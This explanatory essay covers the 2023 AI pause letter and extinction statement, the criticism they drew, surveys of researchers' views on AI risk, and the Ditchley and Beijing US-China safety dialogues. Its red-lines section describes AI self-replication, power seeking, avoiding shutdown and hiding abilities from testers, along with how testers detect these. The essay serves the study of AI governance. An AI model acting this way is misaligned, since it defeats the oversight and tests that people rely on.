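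Unlike the sentence on extinction, the pause letter made a definite demand, so people could argue about whether the demand was sensible, and many did. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter's writers had undermined their credibility with the developers whose help they needed. The definite demand also made it easy to see, in September 2023, that the letter had failed, because no developer had paused. There is no comparable date for judging whether governments have made preventing extinction a priority.

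### Objections to the two texts

LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, publicly disagreed with both texts. He argued that nobody yet had a design for a system as intelligent as a dog, let alone a person, so it was premature to discuss how to make superhuman AI safe. Other sceptics thought the technology too immature to threaten humanity, and worried more about biased and incorrect answers from systems already in use.

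Bengio replied that when experts disagree this much, they are at least very uncertain, and that with stakes so high, uncertainty is a reason for caution and more research. He added that people on both sides have motives to examine, since companies want to make money and researchers like himself find it hard to accept that their life's work might do great harm. His argument is a good reason to study the danger but a weaker reason to rank AI with nuclear war, because experts also disagree about many dangers that nobody would rank so high.

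A different group of critics thought that the warnings distracted people from harm that AI was already doing. The pause letter's first sentence cited a 2021 paper by four of them, known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of ever larger language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) said the letter did not address three ongoing harms: companies exploit workers and take data without permission, synthetic media are spreading, and power is concentrating in a few hands. They objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds" because it makes software look responsible for what its builders do. They wanted laws that force companies to disclose their training data and hold them accountable for their products' output.

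Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the letter also cited, told Reuters that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war. She had argued in her research that present-day AI could already affect decisions about both. After the extinction statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

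The Future of Life Institute answered that it was also worried about present harms and had supported laws against them, including the European Union's AI Act. Hendrycks likewise thought regulators could address "urgent, ongoing harms" and future ones together. The pause letter supports this reply better than Gebru and colleagues allowed, because its requests include watermarks, which they agreed with, and liability. The objection is stronger against the extinction statement, whose single sentence does not mention present harms.

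The underlying dispute is whether attention to one danger draws attention away from another. Both positions are plausible, and neither side offered much evidence. Events over the next six months count somewhat against the objection. According to Axios, public debate during that time concentrated on the social, political and economic risks of AI, and regulators from Europe to China were hurrying to finish their rules. Politicians might have done even more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction, but there is no sign that they stopped paying attention to them.

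Others suspected the signatories of self-interest. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argues that only OpenAI was known to have a model as powerful as GPT-4, so a pause would have given everyone else time to catch up, including companies whose staff had signed. Musk was an obvious suspect because his foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, and within months there were reports that he planned an AI company of his own. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter and that it was "not about one company". The Center for AI Safety criticised Musk's plan because another competitor would leave developers less time for safety.

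Company heads were suspected of signing the extinction statement to get regulation that suited them. Altman had asked the Senate for regulation two weeks earlier. Rules can help large firms by keeping out smaller ones. If a licence costs $10 million a year in tests and paperwork, a company with $1 billion in revenue spends 1 percent of its revenue on it, but a start-up with $5 million cannot pay at all. A warning of extinction is also a kind of advertisement, since only a very powerful product could be so dangerous, and Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* reported that some critics saw the statement as more hype.

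Self-interest does not explain why everyone signed. Hinton had given up his job to speak out, and Bengio signed but also warned that licences might concentrate power. Many of the other signatories were professors with no AI company to protect. The charge is harder to dismiss for the company heads, partly because the text was so short that signing it committed them to nothing. They kept building larger models and remained free to lobby for whichever rules they preferred. Still, people who profit from a warning may also believe it, and their profit does not affect whether it is true.

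### What officials said in London, Washington and Brussels

The British government was discussing existential risk from AI before the extinction statement came out. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. A joint statement on the government's website, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". All three executives signed the extinction statement, which appeared six days after the meeting. Sunak already knew of the idea by then, but the extinction statement gave him and everyone else a public text to refer to.

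Sunak immediately shared the statement on Twitter, commenting that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, and told broadcasters that he wanted people to feel reassured. Two weeks later he appeared beside Hassabis at a technology conference, where someone asked whether he believed in an existential risk. According to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*, he spoke first of jobs and misuse, and then of risks that "some would call existential".

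In Washington, Congressman Ted Lieu signed the extinction statement. President Joe Biden and Vice-President Kamala Harris had already met the same three company heads in early May, and Lazar and colleagues noted that a White House document on AI strategy had mentioned extinction before the statement appeared. The administration later obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, which Anthony Aguirre, who organised the pause letter with Tegmark, called "not nearly up to the task". The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) listed hearings in Congress, White House meetings and a stronger draft of the European AI law among the developments since the letter. The letter probably helped, but the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had given politicians ample reason to hold hearings, and the European Commission had proposed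 its law in 2021.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her State of the Union speech on 13 September. ANSA (2023), the Italian news agency, reported that she attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" and called for a global panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel. She also said that Europe was laying the foundations for "a single governance system".

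Sunak quoted the whole sentence on 26 October, a week before he hosted the summit at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he called loss of control one of "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and told people not to lose sleep over it. But he also said that when so many of the biggest developers warn of such risks, leaders have a responsibility to act. He was giving as his reason the signatures of the company heads, which critics trusted least. He announced a state institute to test AI models and said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Von der Leyen had quoted the same sentence six weeks earlier in a speech in which she promised regulation.

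## Who signs, and whether signatories speak for their field

Von der Leyen and Sunak treated the signatures on the extinction statement as evidence of what AI experts believe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, goes further and asserts "a broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) poses a significant threat of catastrophe. It cites the "hundreds of luminaries" who signed and a survey of researchers. The survey is much better evidence for the claim than the signatures are.

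### How a name reaches a list

People appear on a list of signatories only if someone asks them to sign, they want to, and their employer does not prevent it.

The organisers of a closed meeting invite people who are likely to find it worthwhile, and these seldom include researchers who regard loss of control as science fiction. An open letter usually spreads from people the organisers know to their colleagues, so it can miss whole departments or countries.

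Among people who hear of a statement, those with strong views are the most likely to respond. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Before an event at Harvard University, audience members gave a median estimate of between 40 and 60 percent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. AI researchers who answered almost the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

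A professor with a permanent post risks little by signing, but a company employee may lose a job or break a contract. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Employees can sign without much fear when their chief executive signs first, as three chief executives did in May 2023. The number of signatories from a company therefore depends partly on what its leaders think.

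People who worry about AI risk tend to be likelier to be invited to sign a statement and likelier to accept, but employers can keep worried staff from signing. A list of signatories may therefore exaggerate concern in universities and understate it in companies.

### Six hundred signatures

Suppose 600 AI researchers sign a statement and nobody records how many declined. The published list would look the same whether 150 declined, meaning 80 percent of those asked signed, or 11,400 declined, meaning only 5 percent did. A longer list doesn't solve the problem, since 6,000 signatures and 114,000 refusals also come to 5 percent.

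Counting refusals would help show whether signatories speak for their field, but not everyone who declines disagrees with the statement. Some people don't sign because they dislike a single phrase, never open the email or work for a company that would object. Others sign despite disagreeing with much of the text, as Vardi did with the pause letter. The people the organisers asked may also differ from the rest of the field.

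Surveys have some of these problems too, but researchers can choose whom to ask by a fixed rule, count the people who do not answer, and let respondents give answers other than yes.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) tried to survey everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. In October 2023, less than five months after the extinction statement, they wrote to 18,459 working email addresses and offered most recipients $50 to take part. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention danger.

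Every respondent estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, and each also answered one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random.

| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that this happens within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
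| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, once AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 5% | 9% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Many of them still thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, as did 68 percent of all respondents.

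These are rough guesses. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the respondents asked the narrower question gave the higher median. Respondents also expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those in September 2026, less than three years later. The survey is useful for learning how worried researchers were, but it's a poor measure of the risk itself.

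The bigger doubt is about the 85 percent who did not respond. If none of them would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, the share for everyone contacted falls from 38 percent to about 6 percent. If all of them would have, it rises to about 91 percent. Neither extreme is plausible. Katja Grace, who led the survey, reports in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5 percent median as everyone else. So researchers with a special interest in the danger cannot have produced that figure by responding in large numbers.

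Others objected to the survey's questions. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part and later regretted it, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that the survey "emphasizes baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how it would happen. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich pointed out that some questions assumed people will eventually build AI able to do every task, which not every researcher accepts.

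Grace and colleagues also asked about priorities and speed, so the field's views can be compared with the two statements of 2023. About 70 percent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. That is close in spirit to the extinction statement, though a person can want more safety research without ranking AI alongside nuclear war. There was no majority for slowing down. Asked which rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent of respondents chose a slower rate, 38 percent a faster one and 27 percent the current one. Only 5 percent chose "much slower", the nearest option to a pause. The pause letter therefore seems to have represented the views of fewer AI researchers than the extinction statement did, although it had far more signatures.

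### Surveys published since 2025

The largest of the newer surveys seems at first to contradict the 2023 one. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online to take part, and they analysed 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 percent named existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Malicious use came first with 11 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Most respondents (87 percent) thought the benefits of AI at least balanced the risks.

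Both results can be true of the same people. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction but is certain to increase fraud may well name fraud as the main worry. The 3 percent figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They counted "alignment and control" (4 percent), "advanced AI" (2 percent) and "disempowerment" (1 percent) separately from existential risk. Together the four categories come to about 10 percent, nearly the share that named malicious use, though the true total may be lower because one answer could fall into several categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledged in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

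O'Donovan and colleagues object to the 2023 questions because asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they could predict the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. That is a reasonable complaint, but asking for a single worry hides how seriously people take the others. Their sample may also be less representative. Their reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey, while the responses they analysed amount to about 4 percent of their invitations.

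Other surveys that O'Donovan and colleagues summarise suggest that many researchers are both hopeful and worried. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and classed 41 percent as seeing both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77 percent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing human-level AI. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and found that they, like the public, wanted more regulation. O'Donovan and colleagues' first report on their own data, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), states that researchers "do not speak with one voice".

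People who specialise in AI risk give much more alarming answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 of them between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The panel judged that 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. For the most severe, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5 percent, falling to 12 percent with affordable precautions.

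"Catastrophe" here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction. The panel was also selected for its interest in the subject. Members needed experience in a relevant role, such as AI safety or governance, or a record of research on AI risk, and some had nominated themselves. Of the 826 people invited through the two channels where the team could count invitations, 163 completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts. The same caution applies to signature lists, and organisers rarely publish the numbers readers would need to judge how much self-selection matters.

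### Why people sign and why experts disagree

Surveys can show how many people share a view but not why someone signs a particular text. Everyone Struckman and Kupiec interviewed agreed with the pause letter to some extent and thought it valuable. Many had signed because of problems with existing AI. Benjamin Rosman, one of the early signatories, said he weighed the whole text and signed because "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe". People who declined might have weighed it in much the same way and decided not to sign, but the interviews covered only signatories.

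Experts disagree widely about the size of the danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects guesses at the probability of an AI catastrophe that run from 0 percent for LeCun through about 50 percent for Hinton to almost 100 percent for the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts and found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The experts least familiar with ideas from AI safety were the least worried. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek the arguments out. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

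If unfamiliarity were the main cause of the disagreement, discussion should bring people together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023, while the two AI statements were in the news. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) reports that eleven worried experts and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks reading, debating and making forecasts. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. At the start, the median worried participant put the chance that AI would destroy humanity or cause an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 at 25 percent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1 percent. By the end, the figures were 20 percent and 0.12 percent. Several of the worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the new public attention to AI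 risk, not to the sceptics' arguments.

The worried group and the sceptics could each summarise the other's case well, and both expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from the fact that many other species died out when humans arrived.

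The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would discover that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a larger forecasting tournament, in which four months of discussion barely brought specialists and superforecasters closer together.

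People with very different forecasts can still want the same policy. One sceptic in the eight-week study wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". A consensus statement written over a few days probably relies on such overlap, with wording that fits opinions people already hold. The Pugwash scientists did change some minds about missile defence, but they had years and a narrower question.

### What the public makes of expert agreement

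Most research on how the public responds to expert agreement is about climate change. According to reviews of the scientific literature, about 97 percent of climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, but much of the public believes the figure is far lower. In an experiment published in 2017, the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues asked 2,167 Americans to estimate the level of agreement before and after reading various messages. Estimates rose by about 20 percentage points among those who read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree.

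Another group saw the Oregon petition, an online list of more than 31,000 Americans with science degrees who reject the usual warnings about climate change. This group's estimates fell by about 9 points. People who saw both messages ended up roughly where they had started. The petition's length made a small minority look like half the field, although few of the signatories were climate scientists and millions of Americans have degrees that would have qualified them to sign.

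Telling people that scientists agree changes their estimate of that agreement more than it changes their own beliefs. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues reported an experiment in which 10,527 people in 27 countries were tested on the message that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The message moved a typical person's estimate of scientific agreement from the 50th percentile to about the 68th (an effect of 0.47 standard deviations), but moved their own beliefs about climate change only to between the 52nd and 54th. It did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that scientists also agree that climate change is a crisis made no further difference.

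Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published a related experiment on AI in 2025, though they tested news headlines rather than reports of expert agreement. Across three surveys with 10,800 participants, headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about present harms, which remained the greater worry. This is evidence against the objection that talk of extinction distracts from those harms, at least for the public. Politicians and research funders, who have limited time and money, might respond differently.

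The finding about the Oregon petition should also apply to AI, because readers of any long list are likely to take it for evidence about a whole field. The 97 percent message is harder to copy. Climate scientists agree about the cause of something they can already measure, while AI researchers disagree about the probability of something that has never happened. An accurate message about AI would be that about 70 percent of surveyed researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority, or that their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent. This might increase concern among people who thought that no serious researcher was worried, and reassure people who thought that all of them expected disaster.

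### Agreement in a room, in a field and between countries

Saeri and colleagues defined consensus on a five-point scale as more than 60 percent of experts choosing the median answer and at least 90 percent answering within one point of it. If 65 of 100 experts answer 5, 27 answer 4 and 8 answer 3, there is a consensus. If 5 of those who answered 4 change to 3, there is no longer a consensus, because only 87 experts are within one point of the median.

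For most risks, the experts met this standard in rating the makers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible for addressing them, and they gave governments and regulators similarly high ratings. They disagreed about which risks were most concerning. When each expert chose three main concerns from the list of 24, only 27 percent included the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks. They also disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophes were. The treaty proposal's claim of "broad consensus" is therefore defensible if it means that most researchers think the threat deserves attention, but not if it means that they agree on how large it is.

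A consensus statement can meet almost any numerical standard for agreement, because objectors can leave their names off or get the wording changed until they can accept it. Signatories may also have formed their opinions by reading the same papers and talking to the same colleagues. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) provides an extreme example of shared sources. It put the 2023 survey question to 241 AI models from 33 developers and found a median answer of 10 percent, with far less spread than among human experts. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so 241 similar answers are much weaker evidence than 241 independent opinions.

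Even the surveys are weak evidence of agreement between countries. In the English-language survey by O’Donovan and colleagues, only 8 percent of the researchers who said where they worked were in China. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, 79 percent of the experts came from Europe or North America. According to AI Impacts, researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely than others to answer the 2023 survey but gave higher median estimates of the risk of extinction. That is a reason to doubt that the worry is purely Western, but the result is for Asia as a whole, not China specifically.

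The Chinese and Western names on the Venice statement don't show whether signatories are typical of their field, because the organisers chose whom to invite. For diplomacy, though, it may matter more whether the signatories' governments listen to them. Millionshchikov mattered to the Americans at Pugwash because he could take their argument back to Moscow, though no survey ever established that he spoke for Soviet physicists.

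## Chinese and Western scientists begin to meet: Ditchley Park and Beijing, 2023 to 2024

The first two meetings of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) were Track II dialogues, like the Pugwash conferences. In October 2023, nineteen people signed a joint statement on AI risk after the first meeting, at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Four of them worked at Chinese institutions. Another group met in Beijing five months later, and about half of the signatories there were Chinese.

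### How a Track II dialogue works

Diplomats call talks between governments Track I. In Track II talks nobody represents a government, and in Track 1.5 talks some officials attend in a private capacity. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) draws on Pugwash, Asilomar and handbooks for peace talks to advise people who bring American and Chinese AI scientists together. Fynn Heide signed the Ditchley statement and co-founded the organisation that now runs IDAIS, so the paper's advice is a fair guide to what the IDAIS organisers were trying to do.

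Invitations to such meetings have to come from people both sides respect, and IDAIS had two convenors from each side. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yoshua Bengio works in Montreal and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) reports that FAR.AI organised the first meeting with the Ditchley Foundation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell heads. The Safe AI Forum, founded by Heide and Conor McGurk, now runs the series. The forum began in 2023 as a FAR.AI project and had become an independent nonprofit by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

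The wrong funder can damage a dialogue's reputation, as Cyrus Eaton's money damaged Pugwash's. Guest and colleagues recommend funding from foundations with no party allegiance and no strong position on the other country. The Safe AI Forum states on the IDAIS website that it receives no funding from corporate AI labs. Its donors include an American charity, and the Packard Foundation's grants page, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Refusing company money protects the organisers from the suspicion that AI developers are paying for the rules they want, but the organisers can still work with developers. Their partner in Beijing was the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Guest and colleagues describe as a leading developer of frontier models.

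Guest and colleagues want participants who will follow the rules, think beyond their government's official position and know the people they hope to influence. They also suggest inviting people from third countries to make the meeting feel less like a contest between two powers, although most other countries with leading AI experts are American allies. Foreign-policy and military professionals fill most unofficial US-China talks on AI, as China-US Focus complains. IDAIS instead invited mainly scientists, and some specialists in law and government.

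Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House Rule so that people can speak freely. Under the rule, participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. They also suggest publishing a joint text afterwards. If developers in each country believe that those in the other ignore safety, they have an excuse to ignore it too. A text signed by people from both countries makes that excuse harder to believe.

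IDAIS publishes its statements in English and Chinese, and the versions can differ. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a speaker who praises AI *anquan* may be thinking of data leaks rather than loss of control. Both versions of the Ditchley statement appear in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). In the English version, AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while the Chinese version uses 将 ("will"). AI safety is a "global public good" in the English but 全球的共同利益, a common interest of the whole world, in the Chinese. This loses the economists' meaning, which the later Venice translation kept. The Chinese version is, if anything, the stronger warning, so these differences look more like a translator's choices than concessions to Beijing.

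Once participants have drafted a statement, they have to get it to officials. At IDAIS, scientists have presented theirs in person, and participants can also talk privately to their own governments. Sometimes governments approach participants first. In November 2023, a week before President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping, White House and Pentagon officials asked a group of retired American officers to sound out the retired Chinese officers they were meeting in Beijing, according to The Wire China (2024).

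### The Ditchley statement

The organisers held the first meeting at Ditchley Park, although Gardels places it at Bletchley Park. They published the statement on 31 October, the day before governments opened their AI Safety Summit at Bletchley.

The signers asked for much more than the extinction statement had five months earlier. They wanted governments to register models above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies, monitor large data centres, and require independent audits. They called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. They also warned that even AI systems that do what their designers intend could destabilise existing institutions.

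The Ditchley signers' most drastic proposal was to require operators to immediately shut down any system that crossed a red line, along with every copy. Developers would have to satisfy regulators in advance that their systems would not cross one. Russell said that if developers could not demonstrate safety beforehand, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." But the signers did not name any red lines, leaving that to the Beijing meeting.

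### Five red lines

The second group met at a hotel by the Summer Palace on 10 and 11 March 2024. Eleven of the nineteen Ditchley signatories signed again, including all four from Chinese institutions, and Geoffrey Hinton joined them. In the statement that IDAIS published afterwards, they claimed that scientists and governments had together "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War. The evidence on Pugwash does not justify that much confidence about the scientists' role. They then proposed five red lines, which later meetings could add to.

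The line on autonomous replication or improvement rules out systems that can copy or upgrade themselves unless people both explicitly approve and help. The ban extends to building new systems of similar or greater ability, so it covers an AI that trains its own successor. Engineers may still copy a model onto a thousand servers. Read literally, though, the line would prohibit a fully automated research programme even if a manager had approved it, because no person helped. To check for replication, testers can put a model in an isolated network, give it access to its own files, and see whether a working copy appears on another machine. Self-improvement is harder to spot because it can look like ordinary research, but an auditor could compare the computing power a developer uses with the training runs its staff have authorised.

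The line on power seeking forbids an action rather than an ability. It says no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence", and its meaning depends largely on the word "unduly". An AI agent that trades shares for its owner gains resources, but its owner intended that. An agent told to tidy a database goes too far if it gives itself an administrator's account it does not need. A tester can make such an account available and record whether the agent takes it. In real use, an operator would need logs of what permissions each agent had and how it got them.

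The signers also wanted to rule out AI that would "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. This line concerns what people can do with a model's help, whether or not the model intends harm. One way to measure that help is to test people on a harmless task that needs similar skills. If 5 of 50 volunteers succeed with web search alone, and 15 of another 50 succeed with web search and the model, the model has tripled the success rate. The signers gave no figure for "substantially", so a regulator would have to decide whether tripling is too much, and whether it matters more when the starting rate is higher.

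An AI system crosses the line on cyberattacks if it can "autonomously" carry out an attack that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm. It does not cross the line by writing malicious code for a criminal who directs the attack personally. Testers can build a copy of a company's network, cut it off from the internet and see how far a model gets unaided. After a real attack, investigators would have to work out whether a person had chosen the targets, and the developer's records might be the only evidence. The line is also awkward for defenders, because a system that can break into a client's network with permission, to find its weak points, could probably break into other networks too.

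The last line, deception, covers only systems able to "consistently" mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could or would cross one of the other four lines, so a chatbot that invents a legal case does not breach it. Deception deserves its own line because a system that recognises a test can hide an ability, which makes the tests for the other lines unreliable. Testers can compare a model's behaviour when it appears to be under observation with its behaviour when it does not, or give it extra training on a task to see whether a hidden skill emerges. Researchers can also study its internal workings. Finding nothing would not prove that the model is honest, because it may be good enough at deception to avoid detection.

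The signers acknowledged that these methods needed work. They said developers should have to show, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross a red line. Some of the research was already under way in China. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety, including some on the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry and others on tests for power seeking.

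To enforce the lines, the signers proposed that countries could sell to global markets only if an international audit found that their domestic rules met a common standard. Countries benefit from the safety that others provide whether or not they contribute, so the threat of losing market access is a sensible response to free riding. The plan would need most of the big markets to take part, including the countries whose companies build frontier AI.

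### Company signatures in Beijing

Several Chinese executives signed the Beijing statement, including Zhipu AI's chief executive, Zhang Peng; the head of research at TikTok's owner ByteDance, Li Hang; and RealAI's chief executive, Tian Tian. The organisers' list of signatories includes nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The consultancy Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that Zhang and Li had not voiced major concerns about frontier AI before, and that their companies were not committing to any concrete safety measures because the statement was not binding.

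Silicon UK reported that Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who also signed, found "remarkable agreement" on AI safety and the red lines. However, the organisers had chosen whom to invite.

On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), a release from the organisers. The release does not name the officials or mention any promise by them.

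### Trust, vocabulary and ideas in reserve

American and Chinese experts held a much longer series of talks about nuclear weapons between 2004 and 2019. The US defence department funded them, and some officials attended privately. Santoro and Gromoll (2020), in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, reviewed the talks after taking part in many of them. The Chinese delegates brought stilted, prepared talking points to the early meetings. The regulars met about twice a year and took three to five years to trust each other enough to speak openly. Later, the Chinese participants even began to contradict one another in front of the Americans. Officers from China's nuclear missile force stayed away at first, then sat silently against the wall, and eventually gave papers at the table.

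Terminology was another obstacle. The Chinese associated "deterrence" with blackmail, so they looked alarmed when an American spoke of strengthening it. Agreeing on such basic concepts took four to five years. A more recent dialogue on AI and national security, between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University, also lacked shared definitions. The two teams wrote a glossary of AI terms and published it in August 2024, according to Brookings (2025).

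Supporters also value unofficial talks as a source of ideas that governments can use later. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" of their own. They can adopt an outside idea or deny any connection with it. His colleague Ryan Hass called the Biden administration's only official AI talks with China, held in Geneva in May 2024, "shambolic" because the two sides expected different agendas. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that an unofficial US-China group was discussing AI in Thailand at the same time.

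An unofficial group could clear up an agenda beforehand, but the Brookings dialogue, which had been running for about five years by then, did not prevent the confusion in Geneva. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, one of the dialogue's Chinese participants, found it remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the governments then went more than two years without another official dialogue on AI. Unofficial contact continued during that time. IDAIS met in Venice and later in Shanghai. In October 2025, a separate group of former officials and experts discussed AI and semiconductors in Beijing and wrote joint recommendations, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025).

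### Authority and candour

Trust between participants does not bind their governments. The nuclear talks were meant to prepare for an official channel, which the Americans wanted. After a friendly summit in 2013, many of the Chinese participants said they would recommend one, but Beijing never agreed. In 2019 the American side suspended the talks, partly for that reason and partly because China was sending less senior people. Santoro and Gromoll had still learned a good deal about Chinese thinking from fifteen years of meetings.

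Chinese participants also risk more by speaking freely. For the Hoover Institution's *Think Tanks* (2019), researchers interviewed seventeen analysts at eleven American think tanks in 2018. Several found their Chinese counterparts less frank than before, and one had given up on Track II dialogues because he heard little "beyond the Xi catechism". Chinese institutions needed the central government's approval for topics and foreign guests before hosting a meeting, and new rules generally limited scholars to one foreign trip a year.

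Some of these analysts thought the Americans gave away information and received little in return. Santoro and Gromoll accept that China received more, but reply that most of what it received was already public, while the Americans learned things they could not find elsewhere. Santoro and Gromoll took part in the talks, so they had an interest in defending them, and the more open discussion they describe mostly took place in earlier years. They too noticed the relationship deteriorating.

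Mokry (2025) writes in *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?* that no expert in China works fully independently of the state. Her research suggests that experts have influence if they are close to the party and government, or if the leadership signals that it wants advice. Chinese scientists with close ties may therefore be more guarded in meetings but better able to influence policy afterwards. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who signed the Beijing statement, is better placed than most professors to pass it on to the leadership. Sheehan (2024) found in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that AI safety had also become a higher priority for the leadership but remained tied to geopolitical competition.

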